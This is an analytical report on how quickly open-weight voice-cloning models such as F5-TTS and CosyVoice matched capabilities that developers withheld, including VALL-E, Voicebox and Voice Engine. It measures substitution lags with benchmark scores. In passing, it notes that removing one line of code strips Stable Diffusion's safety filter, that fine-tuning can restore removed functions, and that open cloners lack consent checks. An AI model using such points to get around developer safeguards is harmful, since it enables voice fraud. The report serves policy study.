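# How quickly third-party open models replace AI capabilities that developers withhold

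## What it means to withhold a capability, and what counts as a replacement

AI developers sometimes publish evidence that a model can do something new but keep the model private, usually because they fear misuse. The standard examples come from voice cloning. On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a research paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). Microsoft had also withheld its own voice cloner, VALL-E, for the same reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Voicebox, a generative AI model for speech* (2023).

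A decision like Meta's to withhold Voicebox can delay the spread of a capability, but it does not stop other people from building the same thing. The length of the delay depends on how fast they build it, and whether the delay is useful depends on what happens in the meantime. To measure the delay, we need to define exactly what Meta kept inside the company and what another group would have to produce to replace it.

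### What a developer can hold back

A developer can publish some parts of a trained model and withhold others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure), the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output), the training code, and the inference code that runs the finished model. The training data is another part. The weights matter most to a would-be user, since anyone who has them and the architecture can write inference code or get a chatbot to write it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and training code are public.

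Meta withheld the entire working Voicebox system. Developers can also withhold only part of a system. Some release a model without one type of output. Meta's Chameleon models can process both text and images, but the company released them to researchers with text output only, as a safety measure, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy*. Developers can also restrict a type of input. OpenAI's GPT-4 could handle images as well as text, but Seger and colleagues noted in late 2023 that few customers had access to that function. Or a developer may publish everything except one component. Meta published the code for its first LLaMA language model but gave the weights only to researchers it approved individually, and somebody leaked them a week later.

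LLaMA also shows the remaining form of withholding, in which only selected users get the capability. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks releases on six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, application programming interface (API) and downloadable access to fully open. A model that anyone can query through an API is hard to classify as withheld or released, because the public can use the capability but the developer keeps the weights and can cut a user off. The term "withheld capability" applies only when a developer has shown that its model can do something but does not let the public use that capability, or limits it to selected users.

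A developer can withhold a model's weights and still disclose much about how it was built. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues), the paper that Meta released, describes the training method, number of layers, batch sizes and learning rate. Meta trained the English version on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and described its recordings as public-domain, a kind that outsiders can also collect. Solaiman classes technical papers and training settings as components for replication, which developers sometimes withhold too, though Meta did not. A competent speech group therefore had most of what it needed to attempt its own Voicebox, but had to supply the labour, prepared data and computing time.

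A published paper probably brings others closer to replicating a small speech model than a giant language model, because the small model takes much less computing to train. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters (individual weights). Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3, identifies the cost of computing as the main obstacle, followed by scarce expertise, with data and ideas well behind. Voicebox's main audio model has 330 million parameters, roughly one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

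### The substitution lag and its four end dates

A substitute is a model or service from someone else that does the withheld task well enough for a stated purpose. The definition has to include the purpose because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out, a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. Similarly, a cloned voice good enough for a video game might not pass a bank's voice check.

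The substitution lag is the time from the announcement of a withheld capability to the public release of a substitute that meets a stated standard. The clock starts at the announcement because that is when outsiders learn what is possible. The news also prompts some of them to try to reproduce it, which partly undermines the decision to withhold the model. In the GPT-3 case studies, publicity about the model's abilities was the largest factor that sped up its imitators. Rethink Priorities also estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another six months would have passed before anyone else discovered a model of that ability or the scaling laws behind it, with a range of one to eighteen months.

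Public release is a compromise as the end point for measuring the lag, because some actors gain the capability earlier or later. Commey lists other routes to a capability: theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation (training a new model on the withheld model's outputs). A state agency with such routes may wait much less than the measured lag, while a small hospital that cannot run the open model once it appears will wait longer. A leak of the original weights, as with LLaMA, ends the withholding without producing a substitute, so it should be recorded separately.

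Which release should stop the clock? Four answers are defensible.

The earliest possible replacement is the first published working code that implements the method. This code is useful to researchers, but a person without data and computers cannot use it to clone anyone's voice.

The next stage is the release of the first usable weights, meaning a trained model that people can download and that does the task tolerably well. What counts as tolerable is a judgement, so two observers may date this release months apart.

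Parity is a stricter standard that requires the substitute to score as well as the withheld model on the same test. Cloned speech is usually tested for word error rate and speaker similarity. Word error rate measures whether a listener could understand the speech, and lower is better. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and one wrong word in a sentence of twenty gives a rate of 5%. Speaker similarity measures whether the voice is the right one, and higher is better. A speaker-recognition model compares two clips and scores a clip compared with itself as 1. Genuine recordings of the same person averaged 0.754 in the tests by Le and colleagues. Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9% and a similarity score of 0.681, compared with 5.9% and 0.580 for VALL-E.

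Word error rate and speaker similarity need to be reported together. Le and colleagues trained a reduced version of their model on different amounts of speech. With 60 hours, its word error rate was 2.3%, close to the 2.05% it reached with 60,000 hours, but its similarity score was 0.151, compared with 0.645. An open project that reported only word error rate could therefore claim parity while failing to copy voices, the one capability Meta had withheld. A very low error rate also does not prove that speech sounds natural. Voicebox scored 1.9%, lower than the 2.2% for real human recordings, and speech recognisers find regular, even delivery easy to transcribe.

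Parity claims also depend on how researchers measure similarity and how close a result they require. They compute similarity against either the original recording or a version resynthesised by the model's own vocoder, the part that produces the final sound wave. Voicebox scored 0.662 by the first method and 0.681 by the second. Le and colleagues warn that the second method does not allow comparison between systems with different vocoders, but Meta's headline comparison with VALL-E used it. Ben Cottier, who wrote the GPT-3 case studies, counted a model as a replication if its benchmark results fell within 2% of the original's, a threshold he called "somewhat arbitrary" in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

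The remaining standard is whether a model runs on ordinary hardware, since downloadable weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Kimi K3 needs even more hardware. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights in July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, but Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. Small models distilled from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, however, run on a personal computer. This standard adds little for speech, because a model of Voicebox's size would fill less than one gigabyte of memory at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

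The four dates can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a company announces a voice cloner on 1 January and keeps it private.

| Standard | What happens | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working code | A doctoral student posts a program that follows the company's paper | 1 March | 2 months |
| First usable weights | A volunteer group posts a trained model of middling quality | 1 July | 6 months |
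| Ordinary hardware | Someone compresses that model until it runs on a laptop | 1 September | 8 months |
| Parity | A start-up's open model matches both of the company's scores on the same test | 1 March, a year later | 14 months |

A newspaper could report that open projects caught up in two months, the company could reply that it had kept its lead for more than a year, and both would be right. The order of these milestones can also vary. In this example, a laptop version of the weaker model arrives well before parity, but a very large language model might reach parity long before anyone runs it at home.

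The lag can even be negative. Suppose a free but weaker voice cloner had been in circulation since the previous September. It might be good enough for a fraudster who wants to sound like somebody's grandson for half a minute on a bad telephone line. If so, the lag for that purpose is minus four months, and the company delayed nothing by withholding its model. It is hard to know how good the weaker tool has to be. Meta tested Voicebox against an earlier system, YourTTS, which had a word error rate of 7.7% and a similarity of 0.337, compared with 1.9% and 0.662 for Voicebox. Human listeners, who rated similarity from 1 to 5, gave YourTTS 3.19, Voicebox 3.71 and genuine recordings 4.01. But the listeners were comparing sound clips with a prompt, and nobody was trying to deceive them, so the scores don't show whether a frightened relative would notice the difference.

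How long it took to replace GPT-3 depends on what counts as a replacement. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. But DeepMind kept Gopher private and delayed publishing the paper by an estimated nine months, so nothing changed for the public at that point. Meta's OPT-175B, an equally good model with obtainable weights, took 23 months, and researchers still had to apply for its weights. In November 2022, about 30 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

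### Who supplies the substitute

It also matters where the substitute comes from, because different sources leave different controls in place.

A rival's paid service may be the quickest replacement to arrive and the easiest to use. Its operator can still monitor customers, refuse requests and close accounts, though determined users sometimes get round these checks. An independent open-weight model has no operator with that control, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. Users can also remove its safeguards, sometimes with very little effort. Seger and colleagues note that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

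Open models take more skill and work to use. Rethink Priorities estimated that generating 150 million English words in 2022 would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3 and require almost no skill. Doing it with the open model BLOOM on rented machines would cost $240 for computing, but would also require about three months' work by a very good computer science graduate. Someone who wants to misuse a capability once may therefore prefer the paid service, while an organised group that plans to misuse it every day has reason to prefer the open model.

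Independent open models are seldom exact copies of the models that developers withhold. Before OPT-175B, organisations that built models like GPT-3 mostly made small changes to existing methods. A model should therefore count as a replacement if it does the same task, whatever its architecture.

Restoration, by contrast, means putting back a function that was missing from a model when its developer released it. It requires published weights, so no one could have restored Voicebox, but someone could try it on a model released without one of its output types. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small, chosen dataset and costs far less than training from scratch. Seger and colleagues warned that fine-tuning could reintroduce dangerous abilities that a developer had removed before release. The difficulty presumably depends on how much of the missing function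 the weights still contain. If they contain most of it, withholding one output type should delay others less than withholding the whole model.

### Mixed motives

Meta's statement gave misuse as its only reason for keeping Voicebox private, but safety and commercial motives are generally hard to separate. Seger and colleagues attribute large AI laboratories' move towards restricted access to both competitive concerns and worries about misuse, and Solaiman adds intellectual property. A company that keeps its model on its own servers protects its subscription revenue, its hold on users and the data they generate. Commey observes that it gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Openness can also be self-interested, for instance when a company gives a model away to undercut a competitor's product.

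A developer's motive for withholding a capability does not affect how long open models take to replace it, but it does affect how to interpret what the developer does afterwards. If the only motive was to prevent misuse, an equally capable open model removes much of the reason to withhold, and one might expect the developer to release its own version or at least reconsider. A developer with revenue to protect still has a reason to withhold. Continued withholding is therefore weak evidence that the safety concern persists.

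## Open voice cloning after VALL-E and Voicebox

VALL-E and Voicebox both perform zero-shot voice cloning, which means using a short recording of a person who was not in the training data to produce speech in that person's voice. Microsoft published its VALL-E paper on 5 January 2023, and Meta published its Voicebox paper that June. Both papers described their methods in some detail, and later open models were based partly on those methods.

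### How VALL-E continues a voice

A language model reads some words and predicts the next one. VALL-E, introduced by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, applies the same idea to sound. It takes a text and three seconds of somebody talking, and predicts how the recording would continue if that person went on to speak the text.

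The sound first has to become a sequence of symbols, and for this Microsoft used EnCodec, an audio compressor that Meta had already released. EnCodec cuts a recording into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the slice, and each later code corrects the error left by the codes before it. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of 750 rows and eight columns.

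Cloning a voice then takes five steps:

1. Software converts the new text and the transcript of the three-second prompt into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.
2. EnCodec converts the prompt into 225 rows of codes.
3. A neural network predicts the first column of codes for the new speech, one code at a time. It uses the phonemes, the first column of the prompt and the codes it has already produced. It also decides when to stop, which sets the length of the speech.
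4. A second network fills in the other seven columns in order, predicting every row of a column at once.
5. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished grid into sound.

If x stands for the phonemes, P for the prompt's codes (P₁ for their first column) and c₁ to c₈ for the new columns, the model assigns the new speech this probability:

p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁…c₇, x, P)

Most of the cloning depends on the prompt in step 3. When Wang and colleagues removed the prompt from the first network, the model spoke the words as accurately as before, with a word error rate of 5.9%, but speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

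Microsoft trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a public collection of about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 readers. LibriLight has no transcripts, so Microsoft trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of labelled recordings and used it to transcribe the audiobooks. Training VALL-E took 16 Nvidia V100 processors, a modest number for a large company. The model sometimes skipped, slurred or repeated words because its first network generates codes one after another, with nothing to make it cover each word exactly once.

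### How Voicebox fills a gap

Meta trained Voicebox to reconstruct missing stretches of speech from the surrounding audio and the full transcript. Voice cloning is a special case of this task. The user supplies a short recording, its transcript and some new text, and the model generates speech for the new text as if it were the missing end of the recording, in the same voice.

Voicebox represents sound as a spectrogram, which records the audio's energy in each of 80 frequency bands at 100 frames a second. A small network first predicts how long each phoneme should last. The main network then fills in the missing frames, and a vocoder converts them into a sound wave.

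The main network uses flow matching, a method of turning random noise into data. Let x₀ be a spectrogram of pure noise and x₁ a real one. Leaving out a very small constant, the training software mixes them along a straight line:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 1 it is all speech. The direction along the line is x₁ − x₀ at every point. The network takes the mixture, t, the phonemes and the unmasked audio as input and predicts that direction. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true directions, counted only over the masked frames. To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise and runs the network repeatedly, moving a short distance in the predicted direction each time. Voicebox runs the network 32 times by default, but Le and colleagues found that fewer than ten runs already gave very good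 speech.

Flow matching also made Voicebox faster. At its quickest setting, it produced ten seconds of audio in about 0.31 seconds, about twenty times faster than VALL-E. For this comparison, Le and colleagues wrote their own version of VALL-E and confirmed with Microsoft's researchers that their version ran faster than the original. A well-equipped competitor had therefore rebuilt the withheld system for its own use within about five months.

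Meta's headline similarity scores, 0.681 for Voicebox and 0.580 for VALL-E, came from comparisons with resynthesised audio. Le and colleagues also obtained one comparison with original recordings, in an easier test where the model continues a sentence the speaker has begun. Voicebox scored 0.593 and VALL-E 0.452, a wider gap than between the headline scores.

### What Microsoft said about VALL-E

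Press reports say Microsoft withheld VALL-E because of the risk of misuse, but the company's own documents are less definite. Wang and colleagues warned that people might use the model to fool voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker. They suggested building a detector for synthetic speech and promised to follow Microsoft's AI principles in further development. They did not mention withholding the model.

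Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*, describes the material as a research demonstration and repeats the warning. It adds that a version for real-world use should include a detector and a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voices. These read as conditions for release, but Microsoft does not give them as its reason for withholding the model. AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* presented misuse as only a possible explanation, with the words "This could be because". SiliconANGLE's later account omitted that qualification. Fear of misuse is a plausible motive, but only Meta stated it outright.

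### The substitutes in order

Open voice cloning was already available when Microsoft announced VALL-E. YourTTS, which Microsoft and Meta both used as a baseline, had downloadable weights, so Microsoft could test it. James Betker had also released TorToiSe, a slower but more natural-sounding cloner that he built largely by himself. He trained it on roughly 49,000 hours of audiobooks and podcasts, so VALL-E's scale was less novel than Microsoft implied by comparing it with systems trained on 600 hours or less.

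The table lists the main substitutes, including one paid service.

| Public release | System and builder | What people could get | Training speech | Licence | Clones unseen voices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | YourTTS, academic researchers with Coqui | Code and weights | Small public collections, mainly English | Non-commercial weights | Yes |
| Spring 2022 | TorToiSe, James Betker | Code and weights | About 49,000 hours, plus public collections | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
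| January 2023 | Unofficial VALL-E code, volunteers on GitHub | Training code | Supplied by the user | Open-source | Only after training |
| 23 January 2023 | ElevenLabs | Hosted service | Undisclosed | Proprietary | Yes |
| August 2023 | Unofficial VALL-E X, a volunteer project | Code and weights | English, Chinese and Japanese | MIT | Yes |
| September 2023 | XTTS, Coqui | Code and weights | Multilingual | Non-commercial weights | Yes |
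| December 2023 | OpenVoice, MyShell with university researchers | Code and weights | About 300,000 clips from 20,000 speakers | Non-commercial, later MIT | Yes |
| July 2024 | CosyVoice, Alibaba | Code and weights | 170,000 hours, multilingual | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| October 2024 | F5-TTS, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | Code and weights | About 95,000 hours, English and Chinese | MIT code, non-commercial weights | Yes |
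| December 2024 | CosyVoice 2, Alibaba | Code and weights | Multilingual | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| August 2025 | VibeVoice, Microsoft | Code and weights; Microsoft soon removed the code | Undisclosed | MIT | Yes |
| March 2026 | Voxtral TTS, Mistral | Weights | Undisclosed | Non-commercial | The model does; the downloadable version is less certain |

A non-commercial licence restrains a law-abiding company but does nothing technical to stop a fraudster.

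ElevenLabs supplied the first substitute that required almost no skill. ElevenLabs (2023) announced its public beta on 23 January, eighteen days after Microsoft's paper. The trade site Voicebot reported the same day, in *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023), that the platform used both clones of existing voices and invented ones. Eighteen days is too short to build a product from Microsoft's paper, so the start-up must have developed its system independently. On 20 June, four days after Meta announced Voicebox, ElevenLabs reported more than a million registered users. Many people could therefore already use a less well-documented version of what Meta was withholding.

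VibeVoice is an odd entry in the list because Microsoft built it. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, according to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025). Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the speech-generation code eleven days later. Microsoft explained in the repository, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. The repository still links to the weights. Microsoft did give misuse as its reason for restricting this model, but only after outsiders had been able to copy it.

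Voxtral is harder to count as an open replacement. The Human2AI's *Mistral releases Voxtral TTS, an open-weight model for speech generation* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model can clone a voice from three to five seconds of audio on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Listeners comparing multilingual clones preferred Voxtral's to those of a fast ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time. These results do not prove that the downloadable copy can imitate a new speaker, because some developers publish voice weights without the cloning component.

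### When open models caught up

Under the standards set out earlier, the substitution lags for the two systems are as follows.

| Standard | VALL-E, announced January 2023 | Voicebox, announced June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker open cloner acceptable | Already available (YourTTS, TorToiSe) | Already available |
| Paid service acceptable | 18 days (ElevenLabs) | Already available for almost 5 months |
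| First working code for the method | Less than 1 month | Less than 3 months |
| First usable open weights released afterwards | About 7 months (VALL-E X) | About 3 months (XTTS) |
| Ordinary hardware | About 7 months | About 3 months |
| Parity on published scores | 18 months at most (CosyVoice) | About 16 months (F5-TTS), approximately |

The dates for usable weights depend on a judgement about quality. The volunteers' VALL-E X and Coqui's XTTS could both produce recognisable clones, but neither came with scores from Microsoft's or Meta's test. Anyone who considers TorToiSe good enough would put both lags below zero, because it came out before VALL-E and Voicebox. Hardware adds no delay, because models this small run on ordinary machines.

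VALL-E's parity date is an upper limit, because XTTS or another open model may have passed VALL-E before CosyVoice did. In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested the released version of CosyVoice, but not XTTS, on recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection also used to test VALL-E and Voicebox. CosyVoice had a word error rate of 3.59% and a similarity of 0.66, compared with 5.9% and 0.580 for VALL-E. The two groups used different speech recognisers and measured similarity differently, but the difference in similarity methods favoured VALL-E. Its score used resynthesised audio, which gave higher scores than original audio for both VALL-E and Voicebox, while CosyVoice's score used original audio. CosyVoice therefore probably passed VALL-E by a comfortable margin.

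Voicebox was harder to match. The best candidate is F5-TTS, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2024 with code and weights. It has 336 million parameters, almost the same as Voicebox. In their main test, its word error rate was 2.42%, worse than Voicebox's 1.9%. Its speaker similarity score was 0.66, effectively the same as Voicebox's 0.662.

Several differences between the tests affect that comparison. Earlier research groups had used different subsets of LibriSpeech without publishing their lists of voice prompts, so Chen and colleagues made a new test set of 1,127 samples and released it. They also used Whisper as their speech recogniser, whereas Meta had used HuBERT. In an appendix they repeated the test with HuBERT, with and without punctuation and capital letters in the text, and with two vocoders. The results bracket Voicebox's score:

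| System and test | Recogniser | Word error rate | Real recordings | Similarity | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, Meta's test | HuBERT | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.662 | 0.754 |
| F5-TTS, usual vocoder, punctuated text | Whisper | 2.42% | 2.23% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| F5-TTS, usual vocoder, plain text | HuBERT | 2.16% | 1.86% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| F5-TTS, BigVGAN vocoder, plain text | HuBERT | 2.03% | 1.86% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
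| F5-TTS, BigVGAN vocoder, punctuated text | HuBERT | 1.81% | 1.89% | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The plain-text rows are the fairest comparison, since Chen and colleagues describe that version as equivalent to an ordinary LibriSpeech subset. On those rows, F5-TTS made slightly more errors than Voicebox, which also had the better error rate relative to genuine recordings in its own test. F5-TTS did better on similarity, coming within about 0.02 of genuine recordings, while Voicebox fell short by about 0.09. Parity would remain unproved under a strict rule, such as Cottier's requirement of results within 2%. But a difference of roughly one word in a thousand is negligible for most practical purposes, so October 2024 is a reasonable date for parity.

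F5-TTS matched only part of what Voicebox could do. Meta also trained a version of Voicebox for six European languages, while the released F5-TTS base model was trained on English and Chinese. Measuring the lag for Polish voice cloning, for example, would require looking at other models.

On a small set of 40 recordings, MaskGCT, another model from autumn 2024, beat Voicebox on similarity, 0.687 to 0.64, but had a higher word error rate, 2.63% to 2.03%. Both measures matter because an advocate for either system could cite only the favourable one.

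F5-TTS also ran on ordinary hardware from the start. With 16 generation steps, it took about 1.5 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming card. Its parity and ordinary-hardware dates are therefore the same.

Closed models had improved by then. Seed-TTS, an unreleased ByteDance model, scored 0.790 for similarity on a separate English test, compared with 0.67 for F5-TTS. Their word error rates were nearly equal. Real recordings scored only 0.73, so it is unclear how much of Seed-TTS's lead a listener would notice. Nearly a year later, *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) still listed F5-TTS and CosyVoice 2 among the strong open-weight models, and named Seed-TTS as the most notable system that outsiders could not use.

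### What the published methods contributed

F5-TTS descends from Voicebox through E2 TTS, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2024. E2 TTS kept Voicebox's gap-filling task but removed the network that sets the length of each phoneme. Instead, it pads the text with filler symbols to match the length of the audio and learns which letters correspond to which parts of the audio.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt E2 TTS from its paper, but a small version trained on Mandarin learned slowly. Throughout training, it got more than half the words wrong in 7% of the test sentences, and generating several attempts and choosing the best did not help. They solved the problem by adding layers that process the text before it is combined with the audio, and by replacing the main network with a newer design. They also concentrated the model's generation steps near the start, when the rough outline of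 the speech takes shape. In the Mandarin experiment, the new architecture had a word error rate of 4.17%, compared with 9.63% for the rebuilt E2 TTS.

Chen and colleagues trained F5-TTS with some of the same settings Meta used for Voicebox. In both cases, training hides 70% to 100% of a recording in most examples, removes all the audio context in 30% of cases, and removes both audio and text in 20%. Chen and colleagues credited Meta's paper for the last two percentages. Finding such settings can take many expensive trials, so publishing them probably saved later groups some work. Alibaba's developers also drew on this research for *CosyVoice 2* (2024), which cites both Voicebox and the original flow-matching paper and uses flow matching in its second stage to turn speech codes into a spectrogram.

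Microsoft's follow-up paper, *VALL-E 2* (2024), credits VALL-E with inspiring a series of projects, including SPEAR-TTS, ELLA-V and RALL-E. Some improved reliability by making the model keep track of its place in the text. Microsoft thus benefited from outsiders' work on the method even though it had withheld the trained model.

Public data also helped. LibriLight was available before VALL-E, so anyone building an English model could start from the same recordings. For F5-TTS, Chen and colleagues used Emilia, an open collection of about 100,000 hours of speech, taken largely from online video, that other researchers had published only that July. They filtered it to about 95,000 hours and trained for a little over a week on eight A100 processors. That comes to at least 1,300 processor-hours, or a few thousand dollars at an illustrative rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

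A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that by late 2024 a group could match VALL-E, the model withheld in 2023, with even fewer resources. Chen and colleagues trained a 158-million-parameter version on 585 hours of public English speech. After about 40 hours on one server with eight H100 processors, it reached a word error rate of 2.20% and a similarity score of 0.60. Both were better than VALL-E's published scores, though the tests differed.

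English recordings and computing power were not scarce, so most of the 16 months between Voicebox and F5-TTS probably went to engineering: finding a simpler design, making it train reliably and preparing the data. The gap may also have been longer because few people had a strong reason to match Voicebox exactly once XTTS and ElevenLabs met their needs.

In *VALL-E Revisited*, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens describe how they reimplemented VALL-E from its paper. They presented the study at a Belgian-Dutch AI conference in 2024, almost two years after VALL-E appeared. One reason they gave for the project was that VALL-E's code had not been released. They trained their version on 221 hours of clean speech in two languages, while Microsoft had used roughly 270 times as much speech. They report that their version produces high-quality speech, and they put audio samples online.

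Bozik and colleagues ran into several problems while building the model. The second network became unstable when they trained it with lower-precision arithmetic to save memory and time, so they had to shrink it and adjust its settings. The finished model produced gibberish until they applied the same mask during generation as during training, where a mask controls which parts of a sequence the network may look at. Low randomness settings gave slow speech with frequent pauses. They also struggled to tell whether the model was learning. Their standard accuracy scores kept rising while a measure they had devised, which allows for codes predicted slightly early or late, got worse along the length of a recording. They concluded that accuracy at predicting codes remains a poor guide to speech quality.

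A small team eventually overcame all of these problems, but each one took time, and published code would have removed several of them. Withholding the code as well as the weights therefore slowed replication somewhat. Bozik and colleagues give no word error rate or similarity score, so it is unknown how close the replication came to VALL-E. Meta's experiment with small datasets is a reason for caution, because the reduced Voicebox, trained on 60 hours of speech, produced clear speech that barely resembled the target speaker.

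Once F5-TTS was public, outsiders could skip most of this work. Six months later, a different group released *F5R-TTS* (2025), which added reinforcement learning to the F5-TTS design, rewarding the model for clear words and a close match to the voice. In a Chinese test, the word error rate fell from 2.10% to 1.48%, and voice similarity rose from 0.698 to 0.730.

ByteDance published results for Seed-TTS but gave few details of the model, which it trained on several million hours of speech, far more than any public collection contains. F5-TTS had matched Voicebox but remained well behind Seed-TTS on speaker similarity. This may be because secrecy about methods and data protects a lead better than withholding weights alone, although the amount of training data could explain the gap by itself.

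### VALL-E 2 and Voice Engine

Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024, with two changes meant to fix faults in the original. The first prevents loops by changing how the model picks each code. It normally picks from among the most likely candidates, but if the chosen code has appeared too often in the recent output, it draws again from all possible codes. The second groups neighbouring codes together, which shortens the sequence and speeds up generation.

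Microsoft claimed "human parity" for VALL-E 2. In the Microsoft Research post *VALL-E 2*, Liu explains that this means the model beat genuine recordings on word error rate and on listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity. Liu limits the claim to two sets of test recordings, LibriSpeech and VCTK. A genuine recording can score worse because the speaker mumbled or the room was noisy, so the result does not mean that nobody could tell the difference.

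F5-TTS, an open model, reached automatic scores similar to VALL-E 2's in about four months. Chen and colleagues list VALL-E 2 with a word error rate of 2.44% and a similarity of 0.643 on LibriSpeech, compared with 2.42% and 0.66 for F5-TTS on their own subset. F5-TTS also came close to meeting Microsoft's definition of human parity on a different English test. It scored better than real recordings on naturalness and word error rate (1.83%, against 2.06% for the recordings), but slightly worse on similarity, which listeners rated 3.89 out of 5, against 3.91. In Chinese, it scored better than real recordings on naturalness and similarity but worse on word error rate. VALL-E 2 was not evaluated on this test, so the comparison shows only that F5-TTS had reached the same general level.

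Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took Microsoft's paper as a sign that instant voice cloning would arrive very soon, even though the company had no release plans (Import AI, 2024).

VALL-E 2 remains closed. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page still describes it as purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. Reporters were again more definite about the reason than the company was. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* and The Decoder's *VALL-E 2* both attributed the decision to potential misuse. Their inference is fair, because Microsoft discusses impersonation immediately after saying that it has no plans for release, but the company has not made the connection itself.

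OpenAI was more explicit about Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second sample. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024), the company said it would preview the model but not release it widely, because of the potential for misuse, and mentioned that year's elections. A few partners could use the model if they obtained the original speaker's explicit consent, told audiences that the voice was artificial and did not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added watermarks and monitored use. One group of doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video she had made for a school project.

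OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, before Microsoft announced VALL-E, but kept quiet about its cloning ability for over a year. During that time, the public could hear the model but not use it to clone voices. It powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and six preset voices for developers from November, all based on professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The substitution lag excludes this period because it is measured from the announcement in March 2024. People could already download XTTS and OpenVoice by then, so the lag for basic cloning was negative. Nobody can determine when open models matched Voice Engine, because OpenAI published no word error or similarity scores for it and only a general description of how it works.

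OpenAI never made Voice Engine generally available. The newer speech models it introduced for developers in 2025 came with preset voices only, and The Decoder observed that GPT-4o's audio abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but still only for eligible customers.

OpenAI still restricts voice cloning. Any developer can now create a voice from a written description, but copying a real one requires approval through OpenAI's sales team. The speaker must record a set sentence giving consent, and the customer must upload it with a voice sample of no more than 60 seconds. Each organisation can create up to 20 such voices. Developers can avoid these requirements by downloading F5-TTS, which has no consent check.

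## Models released with one function missing

Meta withheld all of Voicebox, so outsiders who wanted an equivalent had to train one from scratch. Some developers publish a working model and withhold only the function they expect people to abuse. Restoring that function should be quicker than building a substitute, because outsiders can start from the published model rather than repeat the expensive training.

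The evidence comes from only six models released with one function missing between 2023 and 2026, five of which are speech models. Outsiders restored the missing function at least roughly in five of the six, but quality measurements are available for only one restoration.

### How one missing part disables a function

Four of the speech models were released without their encoder, the network that turns a recording of a voice into a set of numbers describing it. The main network needs those numbers, along with the text, to produce speech. The developers supplied the numbers for some voices, so users can have the model speak any text, but only in those voices. The main network may still be able to imitate other voices, but users have no way to get the numbers for them.

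ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 without the encoder, as did the French laboratory Kyutai with Kyutai TTS and Mistral with Voxtral TTS. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (Kim, 2026) examines a fourth example, Supertone's Supertonic 2, which comes with ten preset voices. Kim notes that few systems fit this pattern. Most developers of open voice models either include the encoder, as Alibaba did with CosyVoice, or design the model to take a recording directly, as with F5-TTS.

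The downloadable version of Voxtral cannot copy a new speaker's voice. The public files lack the encoder, so a user who supplies a recording gets an error message, according to *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models.

Suno restricted its speech model, Bark, in a different way. It said that Bark could fully clone a voice, including its tone, pitch and emotion, but that users could choose only from synthetic voices the company provided. The downloaded model could therefore already clone voices, but users had no supported way to make it clone one from a recording.

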